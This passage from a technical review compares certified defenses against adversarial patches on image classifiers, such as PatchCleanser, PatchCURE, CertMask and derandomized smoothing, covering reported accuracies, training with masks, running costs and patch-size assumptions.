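Another experiment suggests that Lyu and colleagues checked masks one at a time. Against a 3% patch, using each mask once gave 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified accuracy, and repeating the same masks six times gave the same result. Shifting the masks to new positions lowered certified accuracy to 74.0%. Checking one mask at a time would produce these results, because only the shifted masks add new labels.

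CertMask's 75.5% is therefore probably a detection figure, which would make 64.9% the highest certified recovery result on ImageNet. For the same reason, the highest on CIFAR-10 would be Greedy Cutout's 92.0%.

CertMask's result for very large patches is also hard to reconcile with another experiment in the paper. Lyu and colleagues report 66.8% certified accuracy against a patch 130 pixels wide, which takes a mask at least that wide to cover. In the other experiment, certified accuracy had already dropped to 62% with 120-pixel masks.

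In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues still treated PatchCURE as the state of the art in masking and left CertMask out of their comparison.

### Why small differences mean little

Many papers copy figures for older defenses instead of rerunning those defenses. Saha and colleagues repeat rows from the PatchCleanser table, as do Lyu and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues describe a unified protocol for all methods, but their PatchCleanser figures for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 match the originals to the last decimal.

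Copying results from other papers can introduce errors. The certified accuracy of Clipped BagNet on ImageNette is 60.9% in the PatchCleanser paper but 69.9% in the CertMask paper. Xiang's ranking is sorted by certified accuracy, yet it has a ViP entry of 49.8% between entries of 40.6% and 38.3%, so the correct figure is probably 39.8%.

Some figures differ between papers for no obvious reason. Older papers give 30.3% for interval bounds on CIFAR-10, while the PatchCleanser table gives 30.8%. BagCert's code was not available, so its designers sent their figures to Xiang and colleagues privately. They sent 22.7% for ImageNet, but their own paper gives 22.9%.

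These differences matter little, but there is a larger one for derandomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi report 57.6%, while the PatchCleanser table lists 56.2%. Using the higher figure reduces PatchGuard's lead over derandomized smoothing from 1.5 points to 0.1.

#### One name, several settings

Two papers can also quote different figures for the same defense because they report different settings. With columns 19 pixels wide, the smoothed vision transformer reaches 69.3% clean and 38.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet, the figures Zhou and colleagues quote. With 37-pixel columns, it reaches 73.2% and 38.2%, the figures Saha and colleagues quote.

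PatchCURE's reported results vary much more. In the PatchCURE paper, Xiang and colleagues report 70.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a setting that balances speed and robustness. Zhou and colleagues obtained 80.9% when they ran PatchCURE against a patch of the same size. On ImageNet, however, they obtained 53.4%, well below the 61.6% for PatchCURE's most robust setting.

Clipped BagNet's certified accuracy depends on the network as much as PatchCURE's does on its setting. The 7.1% in the ImageNet table is for a BagNet-17 without PatchGuard's extra training on masked features. Xiang's ranking also lists a version with that training, which certifies 14.4%.

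This second figure gives another way to divide PatchGuard's 18.9-point lead over Clipped BagNet. If the training is added first, it accounts for 7.3 points and robust masking for 11.6. If robust masking is added first, it accounts for 6.2 points and the training for 12.7. Each seems to make the other more useful, so neither has a fixed share of the lead.

#### Pretraining and enlarged images

PatchCleanser's vision transformer had an advantage on ImageNet because it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. When Xiang and colleagues reran PatchCleanser without that data for the PatchCURE paper, clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.5% and certified accuracy from 62.1% to 61.1%.

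A one-point change can reverse some rankings. PatchCURE's most robust setting is half a point below PatchCleanser's original result but half a point above the new one. Saha and colleagues also retrained PatchCleanser and obtained 61.2%. Their first Greedy Cutout result, 63.1%, is therefore 1.9 points above their own baseline but only 1.0 above the published figure.

Pretraining probably matters more on CIFAR-10. Interval bounds, derandomized smoothing and BagCert use relatively small networks on the original 32×32 images. PatchCleanser and most later defenses enlarge the images to 224×224, which suits networks pretrained on ImageNet.

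The defenses are built on classifiers of different accuracy. Without a defense, PatchCleanser's transformer labels 99.0% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the ResNet-18 that Levine and Feizi report. Part of PatchCleanser's lead over derandomized smoothing therefore comes from its more accurate classifier. It is unclear how CertMask's CIFAR-10 networks were trained, because Lyu and colleagues describe them as pretrained on ImageNet in one place and as trained from scratch in another.

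#### Small test samples

Certification can require hundreds of predictions per image, so researchers sometimes evaluate a defense on only part of the test set. If a defense certifies about 62% of a random sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points for 500 images, 1.3 for 5,000 and 0.4 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

PatchCleanser's own results vary by about as much as these margins. Against a 2% patch, Xiang and colleagues report 62.1% in their main table, 62.2% on 5,000 images and 63.2% on 500. If another paper compared the last figure with the first, the 1.1-point difference would look like a small improvement.

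The margin of error covers only the choice of test images. Retraining the same network can also change the result, and one run isn't enough to measure by how much. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once and used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images of German traffic signs, which gives a margin of about two points. Neither limitation casts much doubt on their main finding that training a ResNet-50 on masked signs raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%.

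## How much of the accuracy gap comes from the network and its training?

PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, while PatchGuard, the best earlier defense, certifies 26.0%. But the two defenses use different networks, trained in different ways, so the gap of 36.1 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of PatchCleanser's double masking alone. Experiments that change the network, the training or the defense one at a time roughly show how much each contributes.

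### What each defense asks of its network

Each proof sets a minimum requirement for the network, but a network that only just meets it may certify very few images.

| Defense | What the proof requires | What a useful certified accuracy also takes |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | layers whose bounds a computer can calculate | a small network trained on the bounds |
| Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard, BagCert | small receptive fields | local votes that agree across most of the image |
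| Derandomized smoothing | any deterministic classifier | training on columns or blocks |
| PatchCleanser | any deterministic classifier | a classifier that keeps its label when masks hide parts of the image |

Small receptive fields are the most restrictive of these requirements for large photographs, because they rule out the most accurate networks. Derandomized smoothing and PatchCleanser work with any network design, so researchers can use them to test how much the design affects accuracy.

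### The same defense on different networks

Salman and colleagues kept the column width and voting rule of derandomized smoothing and changed the base classifier. They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on images that showed a single column 19 pixels wide. The table pairs each ResNet with the vision transformer closest in size and gives certified accuracies for a 2% patch.

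| Base classifier | Parameters | Accuracy without the defense | Clean accuracy with voting | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 69.8% | 50.6% | 19.8% |
| ViT-T | 5 million | 72.0% | 52.3% | 22.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 79.7% | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 126 million | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 81.7% | 69.3% | 38.3% |

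Each transformer certifies more images than the larger ResNet above it, by 3.1 points for the smallest pair, 13.3 for the middle pair and 10.2 for the largest. Voting also lowers clean accuracy less in the bigger transformers than in the ResNets paired with them, with ViT-B losing about 12 points and ResNet-50 about 25.

The likely reason is that transformers are better at classifying fragments. A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring pixels, so it takes many layers to connect the top of a column with the bottom. The filters also process the whole image, most of which is blank. Self-attention can connect any two visible blocks in a single layer, and a transformer can skip the blank blocks. However, Salman and colleagues found that simple patch attacks easily fool both kinds of network when they have no defense.

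Some of the transformers' lead comes from the training settings. ResNet-50 certifies fewer images than the much smaller ResNet-18, which suggests that 19-pixel columns didn't suit it. When Salman and colleagues used 37-pixel columns for both training and certification, ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%. ViT-S gained only 1.3 points, so its lead over ResNet-50 shrank from about 13 points to 6. Most of ResNet-50's gain depends on training with the wider columns, since a ResNet-50 trained on 19-pixel columns certifies only 19.0% of images with 37-pixel ones.

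On CIFAR-10, the transformers lead by 4 to 6 points. Salman and colleagues give the patch size in this test as 4×4, but the results they quote for earlier defenses are for 5×5 patches.

Xiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for PatchCleanser. They trained each of three networks with and without Cutout, a technique that hides parts of the training images. Their version places two 128×128 masks at random positions on each 224×224 image.

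| Base classifier | Accuracy without the defense | Certified, normal training | Certified, Cutout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 82.3% | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.2% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.8% | 59.4% | 62.1% |

With normal training, the ResNet's certified accuracy is 11.5 points lower than ResMLP's, even though the ResNet is more accurate on complete images. Training with Cutout nearly closes the gap in certified accuracy. ResMLP has no self-attention, so self-attention can't be the only thing that helps a network classify masked images.

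The vision transformer, ViT-B, certifies the most images with either kind of training. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to vision transformers' tolerance of hidden pixels, citing earlier evidence. But ViT-B has more than three times as many parameters as a 50-layer ResNet, so its lead of 9.1 points after Cutout training may be partly due to its size.

### Different defenses on the same network

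In the 2026 MRCert experiments, Zhou and colleagues made the opposite comparison, testing column voting and double masking on the same type of vision transformer, PatchCURE's version with limited self-attention. All images were 224×224 pixels.

| Dataset | Patch | Voting: clean | Voting: certified | Double masking: clean | Double masking: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16×16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
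| ImageNet | 32×32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| ImageNette | 32×32 | 96.2% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 89.3% | 68.6% | 98.2% | 80.9% |

On ImageNet, double masking's certified accuracy is 12.2 points higher than voting's against the larger patch and 12.6 points higher against the smaller one. Its higher clean accuracy explains about half of this lead. Against the 32-pixel patch, voting certifies 58% of the images it labels correctly. If it matched double masking's clean accuracy of 81.4% and still certified 58% of those images, its certified accuracy would rise by 6 points to about 47%. The other 6 points come from double masking certifying a larger share, 66%, of the images it labels correctly.

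This comparison may understate the advantage of double masking, because the shared network limits self-attention. The PatchCURE paper reports that narrower receptive fields lower this kind of transformer's clean accuracy. It also describes PatchCleanser as a special case of PatchCURE in which the part with small receptive fields does nothing and the masks are applied directly to the image. With PatchCleanser, an ordinary ViT-B pretrained only on ImageNet certifies 61.1%. The ViT-B that Salman and colleagues used for voting certifies 38.3%, 22.8 points less, but the two networks were trained differently.

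Double masking therefore seems to add 12 to 23 points over column voting when both use a transformer. The difference is similar or larger on ResNets. PatchCleanser certifies 53.0% with a 50-layer ResNet, compared with 18% to 27% for column voting, depending on the column width.

### Dividing up the gap

The results for PatchCleanser with different networks make it possible to split its lead over PatchGuard into steps.

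| Defense and network | Certified accuracy | Gain | Share of the 36.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 26.0% | – | – |
| Double masking, normally trained ResNet | 41.6% | 15.6 | 43% |
| Double masking, ResNet with Cutout | 53.0% | 11.4 | 32% |
| Double masking, vision transformer with Cutout | 62.1% | 9.1 | 25% |

The last two shares depend on the order of the steps, because a transformer and Cutout partly solve the same problem. If the transformer replaces the ResNet before Cutout training is added, the transformer accounts for 49% of the gap and Cutout for only 7%. Together they account for 57% in either order.

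The 43% for the first step probably understates the defense's share of the gap, because PatchGuard's result already includes extra training with features hidden. Without that training, PatchGuard certifies 13.3%, and double masking with a normally trained ResNet certifies 28.3 points more. When both have this kind of training, the difference is 27.0 points. On this fairer comparison, about three quarters of the gap comes from replacing PatchGuard and BagNet with double masking and an ordinary ResNet, and one quarter comes from the transformer.

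The 27.0 points still reflect both a new defense and a network with large receptive fields. PatchCURE's version of BagNet-17, which uses double masking on the network's features and a newer training recipe, certifies 44.1%. So 18.1 of those points can be gained with small receptive fields. An ordinary ResNet adds the other 8.9, though it was also trained differently.

The gap between the original derandomized smoothing and PatchCleanser is wider, at 48.1 points. Better training and a ViT-B close half of it by raising column voting from 14.0% to 38.3%. The remaining 23.8 points are a reasonable estimate of what double masking adds, except for about one point that comes from PatchCleanser's pretraining on a larger set of photographs. The 12.2 points measured on the shared transformer would account for only a quarter of the gap.

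These shares are specific to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained ResNet with double masking certifies 39.4% of images, below the 60.0% that BagCert had already reached. The same ResNet certifies 78.8% when trained on masked images. ResMLP and the vision transformer exceed BagCert's result even with normal training, certifying 62.0% and 77.5%.

### Does double masking work with any classifier?

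PatchCleanser's guarantee holds for any classifier, but the share of images that pass its two-mask test varies widely between classifiers. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of Cutout on several datasets, including Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flower), CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers). The patch covers 2% of the image for Flowers-102 and 2.4% for the other datasets.

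| Dataset | ResNet, normal | ResNet, Cutout | Transformer, normal | Transformer, Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 61.0% | 84.8% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| SVHN | 0.9% | 65.3% | 18.4% | 71.7% |

On SVHN, the ResNet's certified accuracy rises from 0.9% to 65.3%, while its clean accuracy with the defense hardly changes, from 96.6% to 96.9%. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would miss the improvement in certified accuracy.

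Normal training does not require a network to recognize an object with a black square over its most distinctive part. The network can rely on a single detail and still classify complete images accurately. Double masking hides that detail in some masked copies, so the image cannot be certified. Digits are an extreme case because a small stroke can distinguish one from another.

#### Training on the hardest masks

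Random Cutout often hides something unimportant, so the network may not learn to cope with the masks that cause errors. Greedy Cutout, the method of Saha and colleagues, searches for the masks that cause the most trouble for each training image:

1. Cover the image with each of nine 100×100 masks in turn and find the one that gives the highest loss.
2. Try the four 69×69 masks that together cover the same area, and keep the worst one in place.
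3. Repeat the search for a second mask of each size.
4. Train the network on two versions of the image, one with the two large masks and one with the two small masks.

This takes about 26 predictions per image, while checking every pair of small masks would take 666. The greedy search fixes the first mask before looking for the second, so it may miss the worst pair.

The table shows results for a vision transformer on ImageNet with a patch covering 3% of the image. The defense and its certification masks are the same before and after.

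| Masks in the defense | Clean, random Cutout | Clean, Greedy Cutout | Certified, random Cutout | Certified, Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (3×3) | 82.4% | 81.1% | 52.5% | 57.7% |
| 36 (6×6) | 83.1% | 82.0% | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Greedy Cutout raises certified accuracy by 4 to 5 points and lowers clean accuracy by just over one point. With Greedy Cutout, nine masks certify almost as many images as 36 masks do with random Cutout.

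Saha and colleagues also tested other ways to choose the training masks. Random pairs from the defense's own mask sets did no better than ordinary Cutout, certifying 52.7% with nine masks and 58.3% with 36, so matching the masks' size and position is not enough. Another method used a standard technique for explaining predictions to find and cover the region that seemed most important to the network's decision. With a ResNet and nine masks, this certified 46.9%, compared with 45.1% for random pairs and 51.2% for Greedy Cutout. Saha and colleagues suggest that a mask's long, straight edges can also mislead the network, depending on where they fall in the image. A search for important regions might miss the misleading positions that a search based on loss would find.

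Training on the worst masks doesn't always give the best results. On CIFAR-10 with 36 masks, a transformer trained on the worst of all 666 mask pairs certified 89.5% of images, while one trained with Greedy Cutout certified 92.0%. This may be because the worst pair often hides the whole object, leaving the network nothing useful to learn from.

Better training also reduces the differences between networks. Saha and colleagues included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design ideas borrowed from transformers. These are their results for ImageNet with a 2% patch and 36 masks.

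| Base classifier | Random Cutout | Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 54.3% | 58.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 58.3% | 61.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.2% | 63.1% |

The transformer leads the ResNet by 17.8 points with normal training, 7 to 9 points with random Cutout and 4.2 points with Greedy Cutout. Against a 1% patch, ConvNeXt slightly beats the transformer, 66.5% to 65.6%. Convolution is therefore not a serious obstacle to double masking, and much of transformers' apparent advantage is a tolerance for masks that other networks can learn.

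#### Traffic signs

Among recent tests, the traffic-sign study of November 2026 showed the largest effect of training. Saxena and colleagues left PatchCleanser's masks and certification unchanged and trained each network twice, once normally and once on masked signs. For the masked training, they applied a random pair of PatchCleanser's masks to every image. Half the time, they drew one mask of the pair from the 16 positions nearest the centre, where a mask can hide the symbol that identifies the sign.

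| Network | Training | Clean accuracy without the defense | Clean accuracy with the defense | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on attacked signs with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small convolutional network | masked signs | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | masked signs | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

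Masked training adds 52 to 55 points of certified accuracy. Replacing the small network with ResNet-50 adds only 3 to 7, although ResNet-50 has about 32 times as many parameters, uses sharper images and was pretrained on ImageNet. Masked training slightly lowers clean accuracy with the defense, by 0.6 points for the small network and 2.4 for ResNet-50.

Masked training also makes PatchCleanser useful against actual patches. With normal training, the defense lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on attacked signs from 76.6% to 74.6%. With masked training, it raised accuracy from 80.7% to 85.7%.

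Xiang and colleagues' standard setup for PatchCleanser includes Cutout, so the 4.8% is not a fair measure of it. Saxena and colleagues did not test random Cutout on traffic signs, but the SVHN results suggest that it would recover much of the difference. It is therefore unclear how many of the 55 points depend on choosing the defense's own masks or concentrating on the centre.

Saxena and colleagues attribute the improvement to masked training forcing the network to use cues away from the centre of the sign. These cues might include the outer edges of the digits on a speed-limit sign, or background features that happen to appear with certain signs in this dataset. A certificate based on background features would still rule out a successful patch on that image, but the network might be less accurate on signs photographed elsewhere.

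## What does each defense cost to run?

The base classifier does nearly all the computation in these defenses, so the number of times it runs per image is a useful first measure of how much computation a defense needs. That number can differ greatly between predicting a label and certifying it.

| Defense | Runs to predict a label | Further runs to certify it |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, CIFAR-10 | 1 | one set of bounds for each of 784 patch positions |
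| Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard, BagCert | 1 | none |
| Derandomized smoothing, columns | 32 on CIFAR-10, 224 or 299 on ImageNet | none |
| Derandomized smoothing, blocks | 1,024 on CIFAR-10 | none |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 36 if all labels agree, otherwise up to 1,296 | up to 630 |

The voting defenses need almost no extra computation for certification, because it only counts and compares existing votes. Interval bounds require about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary run for each patch position, because every layer multiplies by both W and |W|.

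PatchCleanser stops after 36 runs if the first-round labels agree. Otherwise, each mask it tests whose label differs from the majority adds 36 more. In the worst case, all 36 masks give different labels. PatchCleanser then treats one label as the majority and tests the other 35 masks, for a total of 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 runs. A program that stores its results would need at most 666 runs, one for each distinct masked copy.

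A deployed system never runs PatchCleanser's certification check, because the check needs the true label. The check stops at the first wrong label, so images that fail it can take far fewer runs than images that pass. Certifying every incoming image takes much more computation. MRCert's test for clean images covers every combination of up to three masks. With PatchCleanser's 36 masks, that would be 7,806 masked copies.

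### Measured times on ImageNet

In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues timed the defenses on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, one image at a time. The certified accuracies are for a 2% patch.

| Defense | Time per image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 12.9 ms | – |
| Undefended vision transformer | 16.7 ms | – |
| Clipped BagNet | 12.0 ms | 7.1% |
| BagCert | about 14 ms | 22.7% |
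| PatchGuard with BagNet | 44.2 ms | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser, transformer, 4 masks | 78.8 ms | 44.3% |
| PatchCleanser, transformer, 36 masks | 672.4 ms | 62.2% |
| Derandomized smoothing | 4,740 ms | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard with ablated images | 4,918 ms | 15.7% |

Cutting PatchCleanser's masks from 36 to four makes it 8.5 times as fast but lowers its certified accuracy by 17.9 points. Even with four masks, PatchCleanser certifies far more images than the other defenses in the table. The BagNet defenses are faster, but they can't use extra computing time to increase accuracy.

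With 36 masks, PatchCleanser takes about 40 times as long as the undefended transformer, averaged over test images. An attacked image usually takes longer because the patch triggers the second round. At 16.7 ms per run, the worst case of 1,296 runs would take about 22 seconds. An attacker might therefore be able to slow the system down without changing the label.

Xiang and colleagues suggest spreading the masked copies over several graphics cards, since the copies in each round don't depend on one another. For video, they suggest defending only some of the frames.

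### Why derandomized smoothing has two very different times

The PatchGuard paper gives 388 ms per image for derandomized smoothing, about a twelfth of the 4,740 ms above. Its efficiency tests are part of a set of experiments on ImageNette, but the dataset can't explain the gap, because having ten classes instead of 1,000 changes only the network's last layer. The hardware doesn't explain it either, because an undefended ResNet-50 takes 11.8 ms in one paper and 12.9 ms in the other.

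The two times probably differ because the card processed different numbers of columns at once. Running 299 columns one after another at 12.9 ms each would take about 3,900 ms, fairly close to 4,740 ms. The shorter time is 1.3 ms per column, much less than one ResNet-50 run takes on the same machine, so the card probably classified many columns together.

The PatchGuard paper also describes the network's input as the 25×299 strip. If the program left out the blank part of each image, it would have processed only about a twelfth of the pixels. Neither paper explains the difference.

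Xiang and colleagues later timed derandomized smoothing again for the PatchCURE paper, using a newer card, an RTX A4000. An image processed alone took 2,477 ms, but batches of four cut the time to about 670 ms per image, or 1.5 images per second. The defense used 224 times as much arithmetic per image as an undefended ResNet-50, which matches one full run for each column of a 224-pixel-wide image.

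PatchGuard with BagNet took 11.5 ms in these later tests, compared with 44.2 ms before. So small differences between the fast defenses may reflect how each was programmed more than the method itself.

### Certifying 10,000 small images

Metzen and Yatsura measured how long it takes to certify all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on one V100 card. The times include prediction.

| Defense | Total time | Time per image |
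|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing, columns | 28 s | 2.8 ms |
| BagCert | 39.0 to 48.5 s | 3.9 to 4.9 ms |
| Derandomized smoothing, blocks | 788 s | 79 ms |

BagCert's running time depends on the width of its receptive fields. The version that certifies 60% of images takes 43.2 seconds. Block smoothing takes 28 times as long as column smoothing, close to the 32-to-1 ratio of blocks (1,024) to columns (32).

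BagCert runs its network once per image, but on 32×32 images it is slower than column smoothing, which runs its network 32 times. BagCert's network has about 47 million parameters, compared with 11 million for column smoothing's ResNet-18, and it keeps the full 32×32 resolution in every layer. The single run is a clear advantage on larger photographs: BagCert certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in about seven minutes, or roughly 8 ms each.

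### How PatchCURE saves computation

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network again for every masked copy. PatchCURE runs the first part of the network only once:

1. Choose an ordinary network and a layer at which to split it.
2. Give the layers before the split small receptive fields, and run this front part once on the unmasked image. The result is a grid of features, of which a patch can corrupt only a small window.
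3. Apply PatchCleanser's double masking to the grid, using masks large enough to hide any such window.
4. Run the remaining layers on each masked grid to get its label.

The certificate combines the receptive-field formula, which limits where the corrupted features can lie, with two-mask correctness on the grid, which then guarantees the label. The back part can be an ordinary network with large receptive fields because at least one mask removes all the corrupted features before the back part can spread them.

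For the front part, Xiang and colleagues mainly use a vision transformer with local attention. Each of the image's 14×14 blocks exchanges information only with others in a small group, so a patch cannot affect groups it doesn't touch. Training randomly masks features at the split to prepare the back part for missing information.

The shape of the groups determines the masks. The table uses the receptive-field formula with a 32×32 patch and masks that move one group at a time, which is PatchCURE's default.

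| Blocks per group (height × width) | Groups a patch can reach | Share of the image under one mask | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14×2 | 2 of 7 | 29% | 6 |
| 14×1 | 3 of 14 | 21% | 12 |
| 2×2 | 4 of 49 | 8% | 36 |

Tall groups need few masks, which makes the defense fast, but each mask hides a large part of the image. Small square groups need as many masks as PatchCleanser's standard setting.

### What the split point changes

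The transformer has 12 attention layers. If all 12 are in the front part, the back part only averages the features and applies one linear layer, so running it dozens of times takes almost no compute. Moving the split earlier gives the back part more layers, which the defense must run for every mask. These results are for ImageNet with a 2% patch, on the A4000 card.

| Defense | Layers in the front part | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
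|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended transformer | – | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2 groups | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, 14×1 groups | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE, 2×2 groups | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2 groups | 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2 groups | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2 groups | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
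| PatchCURE, 14×2 groups | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE, 14×1 groups | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| PatchCURE, 2×2 groups | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | – | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | – | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| Smoothed vision transformer, faster setting | – | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE runs at almost the same speed as the undefended transformer. With 14×2 groups, moving the split from the end of the network to the start makes the defense about ten times slower and raises clean and certified accuracy by about 4 points each. Placing the split just three layers before the end gives most of that gain in certified accuracy.

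Changing the masks has a much larger effect. With the split at the start, replacing 14×2 groups with 2×2 groups raises certified accuracy by 13.8 points, but the defense is then essentially PatchCleanser and handles only two images per second.

In the table, PatchCleanser's faster setting is an exception to Xiang and colleagues' claim that PatchCURE achieves the best accuracy at every speed. It certifies more images than PatchCURE's 14×1 version with no front layers and is 50% faster, although its clean accuracy is half a point lower. PatchCURE's advantage is clearest at high speeds, which PatchCleanser cannot reach even with very few masks.

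The advantage at high speeds comes largely from double masking. With PatchGuard's robust masking, a transformer with 14×1 groups certifies 29.9% of images at 188.7 images per second. PatchCURE's double masking certifies 47.1% with the same groups and is less than 4% slower.

Running a bigger network is another way to use extra time. ViT-L with all its layers in the front part reaches 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images per second. The smaller transformer with nine front layers nearly matches it on all three measures and uses less than half the memory.

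On CIFAR-10, PatchCURE certifies 67.6% of images at 190 images per second with 14×2 groups and 12 front layers, and 80.5% at five images per second with 2×2 groups and three front layers. PatchCleanser certifies 86.5% at 3.8 images per second in the same comparison.

PatchCURE can also raise alarms instead of recovering labels, by comparing labels under single masks. In this mode, its fastest version certifies 64.7% of ImageNet images at 197 images per second. Minority Reports with an ordinary transformer certifies 74.3%, but at 2.5 images per second.

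### Challenger masking

The PatchCleanser paper also describes a variant, challenger masking, that avoids the worst case of 1,296 runs. It has the same first round of 36 masks. If the labels disagree, masks compete in pairs:

1. Pick any mask as the current candidate.
2. Pick a challenger, which is a remaining mask that gave a different label.
3. Apply both masks together. If the result is the challenger's label, discard the candidate and put the challenger in its place. Otherwise, discard the challenger.
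4. Repeat until all the remaining masks have the same label, and return that label.

In the earlier dog example, masks A and B give "cat", C gives "dog" and D gives "fox". Suppose the defense starts with A as the candidate and tests it against D. Applying both masks gives "fox", so D replaces A. Applying C and D together gives "dog", so C replaces D. Finally, applying B and C together still gives "dog", so the defense eliminates B. Only C remains, and the defense returns "dog".

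The certificate again relies on two-mask correctness. Let m* be a mask that hides the patch. Then m* gives the true label y, and so does any pair of masks that includes m*. Therefore m* beats every mask with a different label, whether m* is the candidate or the challenger. The defense never discards m*, so the last remaining label must be y.

Every contest discards one mask, so 36 masks allow at most 35 contests and the total is at most 71 runs. Challenger masking has slightly lower clean accuracy because it may accept a dissenting label after a few contests, while double masking accepts one only if the label stays the same whichever second mask is added. On a clean image, a wrong label from a mask that hides the object therefore has a better chance of being accepted under challenger masking. Xiang and colleagues chose double masking as their main method for this reason.

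### CertMask's single round

Lyu and colleagues present CertMask as a faster alternative to PatchCleanser because it applies one round of masks and its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks. But CertMask uses many more masks than PatchCleanser.

Their coverage condition concerns the centre of the patch. In one dimension, a mask of width M hides a patch of width p if the patch's centre lies within the middle M − p pixels of the mask. Covering an image of width L once therefore takes ⌈L/(M − p)⌉ masks. To hide every patch k times, CertMask writes k as a product a × b and packs the masks a times as densely along one axis and b times as densely along the other:

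number of masks = ⌈aL/(M − p)⌉ × ⌈bL/(M − p)⌉

In the main ImageNet setting for a 2% patch, L = 224, M = 48, p = 32 and k = 3 × 2, so the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

| Method | Runs if all labels agree | Most runs possible | Recovery proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, double masking | 36 | 1,296 | yes |
| PatchCleanser, challenger masking | 36 | 71 | yes |
| CertMask, k = 6 | 1,176 | 1,176 | no |

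In this setting, CertMask needs almost as many runs for every image as double masking needs in its worst case. With 64-pixel-wide masks, the size PatchCleanser uses, it would still need 294 runs per image. Lyu and colleagues report no running times, and they compare CertMask's growth rate only with double masking, not with challenger masking.

CertMask's four theorems establish when a mask hides a patch, how many masks full coverage requires, and how close one of the method's two layouts comes to the minimum. They don't address the final vote.

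The theorems also don't match the voting rule, because they guarantee that at least k masks hide the patch, while the rule checks for a label that appears exactly k times. Along one axis in the main setting, the masks start eight pixels apart, and two of them normally hide the patch. If the patch's edge lines up with the edge of a mask, three do. The true label can then appear nine times instead of six, and the rule fails as it did with the seventh "dog" label in the earlier example.

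## What if the patch differs from the one the defender planned for?

A certificate against a 32×32 square covers every patch that fits inside such a square, and no others. An attacker may print a larger sticker, a long thin one, or two stickers. Some defenses then need new masks, while others let the defender compute a new certificate from the existing votes.

### Which defenses need a patch size in advance?

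PatchGuard and PatchCleanser use the assumed patch size to classify an image. It sets the width of the window that PatchGuard removes and of the masks that PatchCleanser applies. Derandomized smoothing, Clipped BagNet and BagCert use the size only for the certificate. Their votes and label are the same whatever size the defender assumes, so they can use one set of votes to certify against any number of sizes.

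This means that each image has its own largest certified patch. With columns s pixels wide, a lead of L votes covers a patch m pixels wide if L > 2(m + s − 1), or

m < L/2 − s + 1

In the earlier example, 180 of 224 columns voted for dog and 30 for cat, with s = 19. That lead of 150 votes certifies the prediction against every square patch up to 56 pixels wide.

Training a network for one patch size seems to make it only slightly worse at others. Levine and Feizi found that the best column width hardly depended on the patch size, so one trained network can be used for many sizes. Metzen and Yatsura report that on CIFAR-10, a single BagCert network was close to the best at every patch size they tested, up to 10×10.

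A patch larger than the planned size voids the guarantee in every defense. One extra pixel is enough to void PatchCleanser's. Its standard masks for a 32-pixel patch are 64 pixels wide, and the first two start at pixels 0 and 33. A 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64, so the first mask misses the patch's last column of pixels and the second misses its first column. No mask hides the whole patch, so the proof fails. A strip one pixel wide may be too small for a successful attack, but nothing guarantees that. In PatchGuard, any corrupted feature outside the removed window can add unlimited evidence for a wrong class.

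### The price of guessing too large

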